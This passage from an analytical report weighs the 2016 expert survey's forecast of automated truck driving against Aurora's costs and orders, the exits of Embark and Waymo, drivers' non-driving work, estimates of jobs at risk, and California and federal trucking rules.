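The 85-cent price also differs from the cost of providing the system, which is closer to the survey's wording. Aurora designed its newest hardware to last a million miles and expects it to cost at most half as much as the previous version (Lockridge reports the same targets). A $100,000 set of hardware would add 10 cents a mile if it lasted a million miles, and 40 cents if it lasted 250,000. The cost of remote assistance depends on how many trucks each person can watch. At 60 miles per hour, someone who costs $50 an hour would add 83 cents a mile when watching one truck,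 which would use up most of the saving on the driver, and about eight cents when watching ten.

If Aurora meets its durability targets and needs few remote staff, it could provide the system for well under 85 cents a mile, excluding development costs. But the hardware has been carrying freight for only a few months.

### What Aurora spends now, and what it has sold

Aurora's trucks appear to have cost about $7.50 a mile in early 2026, more than three times the average for a truck with a human driver. Aurora reported $6 million in direct costs for its services in the first quarter, and its trucks covered about 800,000 miles for customers between the end of January and the end of April, based on the running totals in its shareholder letters. The estimate is rough because the two periods overlap by only two months.

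This overstates the necessary cost of driverless haulage. Many of those miles had a paid safety driver or observer on board, the trucks carried older, more expensive hardware, and Aurora was spreading its fixed costs over a tiny fleet. The survey was about feasibility, not adoption, so costs that are high only because there are few trucks arguably shouldn't count against the machine. But nobody has yet run a fleet large enough to show how far costs would fall.

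Aurora spends far more on research than on hauling freight. Transport Topics reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the company had revenue of $2 million and an operating loss of $266 million, and spent $211 million on research and development. Whether development spending counts toward "more cheaply" is debatable. It should probably be left out when comparing a machine with a driver, because the money is spent whether or not the next truck runs. But it affects whether the company survives long enough to finish developing the technology.

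Aurora had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. At its planned 2026 spending of $190 million to $220 million a quarter, that would last until about the end of 2027. Aurora says it has enough to reach positive cash flow in 2028, but that forecast relies on rising revenue, lower capital spending and some further share sales.

For now Aurora mostly sells a full haulage service, providing both the truck and the driving for a little over $2 a mile. It expects to have 200 driverless trucks at the end of 2026, bringing in revenue at a rate of $80 million a year. That is $400,000 per truck, or 200,000 miles at $2 a mile, more than twice what the average truck covers. In October, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported a further forecast that revenue in 2027 would be 150% above its late-2026 level. For comparison, Aurora's revenue in 2025 was $3 million.

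In spring 2026 Hirschbach Motor Lines, a haulage company that already uses Aurora's service, signed a memorandum of understanding to own and run 500 trucks with Aurora's system, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. This is the largest order so far, but it is not yet firm. Aurora expected a definitive agreement later in 2026 and estimated the potential revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. At 85 cents a mile and 200,000 miles per truck each year, the 500 trucks would bring in $85 million a year, so the estimate is reasonable if the trucks are delivered and run about that many miles.

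An order of that size would show that an experienced haulage company expects the trucks to pay for themselves. It would be weaker evidence that the trucks cost less per mile. When an analyst asked Urmson why customers were signing up, he said adding capacity and making better use of equipment mattered much more than lower driver costs.

### Why Embark and Waymo stopped

Two companies left self-driving trucking in 2023, before anyone had a regular driverless service on US highways. One was Embark, which Alex Rodrigues and Brandon Moak founded in 2016. Embark planned to have its software drive the highway part of a trip and people drive the local legs. In early 2018, one of its trucks crossed the United States from Los Angeles to Jacksonville, Florida, with a safety driver at the wheel.

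Embark joined the Nasdaq in November 2021 by merging with a shell company that was already listed. The deal valued Embark at about $5.2 billion, though it had no meaningful revenue and did not plan to start commercial driverless service until 2024.

On 3 March 2023 Rodrigues, the chief executive, told staff that Embark would lay off about 70% of them and that the rest would wind the company down. He said investors had turned away from companies without revenue. Truck manufacturers were also taking longer than expected to produce vehicles suited to driverless work, which delayed any large-scale service. The board had looked for alternatives and found none that would keep the company going. That May, Applied Intuition, a Californian company that sells software for developing and testing self-driving vehicles, agreed to buy Embark for about $71 million, or 1.4% of its value when it listed.

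Waymo began developing self-driving trucks in 2017 and carried freight in Texas with safety drivers aboard. In July 2023 it paused most of this work to focus on robotaxis, where it saw a better commercial opportunity.

One explanation for these exits is that the companies ran out of capital before they could finish a feasible product, and this fits Embark. Rodrigues had an interest in blaming the market, but his account of the manufacturers' delays is believable, since Aurora later had to put observers in its trucks at Paccar's request. Aurora raised far more money and began driverless deliveries about two years after Embark closed. By March 2026 it had accumulated losses of $5.4 billion, some of them accounting write-downs, while Embark never had access to money on that scale.

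Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, could have paid for both trucks and robotaxis, so lack of capital does not explain Waymo's decision to leave trucking. Waymo may have concluded that self-driving trucks could not compete with human drivers on cost any time soon. It may also have just expected robotaxis to pay off first, in which case its exit is weak evidence of whether self-driving trucks were feasible.

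In 2023, investors' reluctance and the unfinished technology were probably parts of the same problem, since a product years from earning money needs patient investors. Aurora has since shown that trucks could be made to drive themselves with enough money and time, but not that they can compete on cost. It aims for its revenue to cover the direct cost of its services by the end of 2026. If it manages that at a little over $2 a mile, it will haul freight for about what it costs to run the average truck with a human driver. If it is still far short with 200 trucks on the road, the small size of its fleet will no longer explain much of the shortfall.

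## The rest of a truck driver's job, and the law

The abstract of the 2017 survey paper lists "driving a truck (by 2027)" among the things AI would do better than people, but the surveyed researchers answered a question about the occupation "truck driver". Driving is only part of that occupation, so a machine could drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person and still be unable to do the rest of the job.

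AI Impacts warned readers against confusing the survey's narrow tasks with its occupations. The abstract includes dates from both sets of questions, such as those for writing a school essay, which was a narrow task, and truck driver, which was an occupation. A narrow task should become automatable much earlier than an occupation with a similar name. For example, AI Impacts wrote that "math research", the survey's label for a task about proving theorems, should be automated before the job of math researcher, because "the '-er' is all-important". The survey gives no separate date for the task of driving a truck.

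An occupation becomes fully automatable only when machines can do the last of its tasks. If $p_i$ is the chance that machines can do task $i$ by a given date, and the tasks are independent, the chance for the whole job is

$$P(\text{job}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose a respondent gave highway driving a 75% chance by 2027 and four other parts of the job a 90% chance each. The chance for the whole job would be $0.75 \times 0.9^4$, or about 49%. Someone who reasoned this way could give AI about even odds of replacing truck drivers while being fairly confident that trucks would drive themselves. In practice the tasks are linked, since better robots would help with several of them. That raises the chance for the whole job, though never above the 75% for its hardest part. Nobody knows how many respondents considered work at loading docks, and some probably thought only of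 highway driving.

### What drivers do besides driving

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* lists drivers' usual duties besides driving. They secure cargo with ropes, chains or covers, inspect the trailer before and after each trip, log their hours, report mechanical problems and keep the truck clean and in working order. Some also load and unload cargo. Drivers who own their trucks also have to find customers and do the accounts.

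This work takes up a lot of the day. *Driverless?* (Viscelli, 2018) describes a typical long-distance load of about 500 miles. The highway part takes around nine hours. Delivering that load and collecting the next one can take another six to eight, though much of this is waiting, which is much less of a problem for a machine than for a person.

Viscelli expected companies to adopt what he called exit-to-exit automation, also known as terminal-to-terminal haulage. A local driver brings the trailer to a yard beside the highway, a driverless truck hauls it to another yard, and a second local driver delivers it. The table shows who he expected to do the remaining work and the present state of automation.

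| Work | Who does it in terminal-to-terminal haulage | What machines can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Terminal staff | Sensors find low tyre pressure and some other faults, but people fix them |
| Coupling trailers | Terminal staff and local drivers | Robotic yard trucks can do it in some freight yards |
| Backing into docks | Local drivers | Robotic yard trucks can do it in some freight yards |
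| Loading and securing freight | Warehouse staff and local drivers | Robots unload loose boxes in some warehouses |
| Fuelling | Terminal staff | Little in ordinary use |
| Logs and paperwork | Office staff and software | Most of it |
| Breakdowns | Repair crews | The truck can stop safely and call for help |
| Dealing with customers | Local drivers and office staff | Software handles bookings and tracking |

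Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, argued that the non-driving work would stay in demand even if trucks drove themselves. At the time they knew of no widespread testing of machines that load or unload trucks, according to Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs*. Boston Dynamics has since deployed a robot called Stretch to unload boxes from trailers. Outrider, a Colorado company, has built self-driving yard trucks that connect a trailer's brake hoses with a robotic arm. But no machine in ordinary commercial use is known to chain an excavator to a flatbed trailer, change a tyre on the shoulder of a highway or fit snow chains in a storm.

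The survey asked about "machines" in the plural, so a driverless truck, a robotic yard truck and an unloading robot could reasonably pass its test together. Nobody has yet combined them into a service that replaces a driver from the first inspection to the final signature. Driverless trucks that run only between terminals leave the driver's remaining tasks to other people, which may suit a haulage company but does not automate the occupation.

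However, many truckers already do little except drive. Viscelli found this among drivers who haul trailers between the terminals of parcel companies and of less-than-truckload carriers, which combine several customers' freight in one trailer. Some union contracts limit drivers to driving. When a truck breaks down, company drivers usually call for a repair crew, as a driverless truck would.

Contact with customers is harder to classify. Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021), in *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed four truck drivers, one of whom thought it very important to connect with people in warehouses and not leave everything to a machine. The 2016 survey's instructions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, so the pleasure of dealing with a person does not count, but a machine would still have to get busy warehouse staff to accept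 a late delivery.

### How many jobs highway automation could reach

The United States had 2,235,100 jobs for heavy truck drivers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The trucks are mostly vehicles of more than 26,000 pounds (about 12 tonnes). Only 40% of the jobs are in the truck transportation industry. Wholesalers employ 12% of the drivers, manufacturers 7% and construction companies 6%, and another 7% are self-employed.

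The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers* lists another 1,531,300 jobs in 2024 for drivers of lighter vehicles who deliver goods locally, including those who also sell what they carry. Together with heavy-truck driving jobs, these total nearly 3.8 million. Light-truck drivers alone numbered 1,003,960 in May 2023, according to a bureau survey of employers that excludes the self-employed.

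Highway automation would affect only a fraction of truck drivers. To estimate how many, Viscelli started with the types of haulage that involve long highway trips and little other work for the driver. For each type, he divided the large companies' revenue by the revenue per driver, which gives an approximate number of drivers.

| Type of haulage | Revenue of large companies | Revenue per driver | Jobs at risk |
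|---|---|---|---|
| Full truckloads, ordinary trailers | $30.5 billion | $174,000 | 175,000 |
| Full truckloads, refrigerated | $7.6 billion | $209,000 | 36,000 |
| Less-than-truckload | $33.7 billion | $266,000 | 51,000 |
| Parcels | Not used | Not used | 32,000 |

Viscelli judged that about 40% of less-than-truckload drivers drive between terminals, so the figure for them is 40% of the 127,000 drivers that the division gives. For parcels, he counted the tractors owned by UPS and FedEx. The total is 294,000 jobs, or about 13% of heavy-truck jobs in 2024. It leaves out small companies, which he thought would struggle to buy and run driverless trucks. The total is therefore partly a forecast of adoption, and it underestimates the number of drivers whose highway work a machine could do.

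Gittleman and Monaco used a federal survey of trucks to estimate how many of the 1.7 million people who drove heavy trucks in 2016 worked over long distances. The 1.7 million excludes delivery and sales drivers, whom news reports often include when they count three million truckers or more. Their upper estimate was about 400,000 long-distance jobs. The truck survey dated from 2002, so the estimate depends on long-distance work having kept roughly the same share of the industry.

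The percentage is much higher when measured in hours. The federal Commodity Flow Survey for 2017 contains nearly 1.5 million truck shipments of more than 150 miles. Mapping software can divide each trip into highway stretches, where speeds average at least 50 miles per hour, and slower local stretches. If driverless trucks handled all the highway stretches, they would replace up to 94% of drivers' hours on these trips.

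This figure is compatible with the estimates of 294,000 and 400,000 jobs because it is a share of long-distance work only, and long-distance drivers hold a minority of truck-driving jobs. It also includes drivers' rest breaks. On a 1,000-mile trip with 50 miles of slow local roads, highway driving takes up about 90% of the driving time. Counting a ten-hour break as highway time raises the share to 94%.

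The share of long-distance hours that driverless trucks could cover also depends heavily on where they can run. If they ran only within and between the southern states, which have little snow, they would cover 10% of those hours. If they also ran in the rest of the country from April to September, they would cover more than half. Most of the jobs at risk in the larger estimates are therefore on roads where driverless trucks would have to operate in winter conditions.

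Viscelli thought that new local jobs, created by moving trailers to and from highway yards and by growth in online shopping, might eventually outnumber the highway jobs lost, though at lower pay. The shipment data suggest that the trailer-moving jobs alone would not be enough. If cheaper haulage increased long-distance freight by half, the local driving at each end would grow from about 6% of today's long-distance hours to about 9%. Most of the growth Viscelli had in mind would have to come from parcel delivery, which is a different job.

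### Three readings of the question

The narrowest reading of the survey question covers only long-distance highway driving. Machines would have to drive between highway yards better and more cheaply than people, in all the places and weather where truckers do this work. A person could still couple the trailer and deliver it. The abstract's phrase "driving a truck" suggests this reading, and its standard is the one driverless trucks are closest to meeting.

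Driverless trucks have spread more slowly than in the most aggressive timetable Viscelli considered realistic in 2018. Under that timetable, they would be running between yards on Interstate 10 in the Southwest by 2025 at the latest, and there would be several thousand of them by 2028. Aurora's routes now extend along that highway to Phoenix, but the company was aiming for only about 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026.

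Most of Viscelli's interviewees thought self-driving trucks were decades away from handling local driving, but it may come sooner. In September 2026, Kodiak's trucks were already driving the streets at either end of their Texas deliveries, with an observer aboard. These streets are easier than most city streets. Viscelli pointed out that the industrial roads near interstates have few pedestrians and slow traffic, and can suit a self-driving truck better than the interstate does.

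The question can also be read as covering the whole job of a heavy-truck driver. This reading fits the wording best, because the question was when an occupation would be fully automatable. Machines would need to handle construction sites and crowded city docks as well as highways, and do the non-driving work in the table. They would also have to manage tankers, car transporters and oversized loads, which have their own rules and equipment. Being able to replace the 294,000 drivers in Viscelli's estimate would not be enough, since nearly two million others work in the same occupation.

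The survey's phrase "truck driver" can be stretched to cover everyone who drives a truck for a living, including those in the 1.5 million delivery and sales jobs. To replace these workers, a machine would also have to carry parcels up stairs, or restock a shop's shelves and take the next order, which is a problem for robotics more than for self-driving software. Few respondents probably had these jobs in mind.

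### Feasible but forbidden, and feasible but not bought

The survey's instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" is easiest to apply when the law is the only obstacle. Until 28 April 2026, California banned even the testing of self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds. Popa reports that the permits the state gave Aurora and Kodiak in August require a safety driver at the wheel. A truck that can legally drive itself into Phoenix with an empty cab would need a driver to continue west on the same highway into California. The software would be just as capable there, so the restriction does not count against the forecast.

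California bars companies from testing self-driving trucks on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the truck is taking a direct route between destinations. Companies will therefore learn less there about driving on the slow local streets that are part of a trucker's job.

On 5 August, Teamsters California, part of the union that represents many truckers, asked the Alameda Superior Court to repeal the rules. It argues that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles avoided a duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. Repeal would be a serious setback for Aurora and Kodiak in their home state. But a court could accept the argument about economic effects without judging how well the trucks drive, and such a ruling would not be evidence about whether driverless trucks are feasible.

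A federal rule about breakdowns is harder for driverless trucks to meet. When a truck stops on the shoulder, its driver has ten minutes to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, as far as 200 feet (60 metres) away on a divided highway. A truck with nobody aboard cannot do this. Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates interstate trucking, to accept flashing lights on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024, and Aurora went to court. In October 2025 the agency gave Aurora a three-month waiver, the longest a waiver can last. The agency can also grant exemptions of up to five years.

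This rule is a purely legal obstacle if the lights warn approaching traffic as well as triangles do. If they are less effective, the machine does this part of the job worse than a person would, which counts against it under any reading of "better" in the forecast.

Congress could settle the matter with the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which Representative Vince Fong of California introduced in July 2025. The act would let trucks with no one aboard cross state lines under a single federal framework and use lights on the cab instead of warning triangles. It lapses if it has not passed by the time the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The act would change where the trucks may run, and perhaps how soon companies buy them, but it would not change what the trucks are able to do.

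If nobody bought a legal driverless truck, that alone would not show whether it satisfied the survey. Viscelli doubted that haulage companies with less than $100 million in revenue could make the change, because they lack the necessary capital and expertise. If such a company kept its drivers for that reason, or because it distrusted the machine, the job could still be automatable. But if it kept them because they cost less, the machine would have failed the survey's requirement to be cheaper.

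A truck that can run only in dry southern states fails for a different reason, because changing the law or finding more buyers would not enable it to cross a snowy mountain pass. It might replace a driver who never leaves Arizona, and the survey did not specify a country or region. But it is hard to call the job "fully automatable" if the machine cannot do it for half the year in much of the United States.

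Employment forecasts concern adoption, so they cannot show whether the 2027 date is right. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* (2025), 62% of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer truck-driving jobs over the next two decades, compared with 33% of the US public. A further 21% of the public were unsure. The pattern reversed for jobs overall, with 39% of experts expecting fewer, compared with 64% of the public. Quartz puts the number of experts at more than 1,000.

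The 62% is a share of people, not a probability, and "fewer" could mean a small decline or a collapse. An expert could expect fewer jobs because driverless trucks take over Texas highways, without believing that a machine will ever do the whole job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that heavy-truck jobs will grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034, to about 2.3 million. This projection is compatible with the experts' view, since the decline they expect could come after 2034. It is also compatible with the 2016 forecast, because companies could keep hiring drivers for years after a machine was able to replace them.
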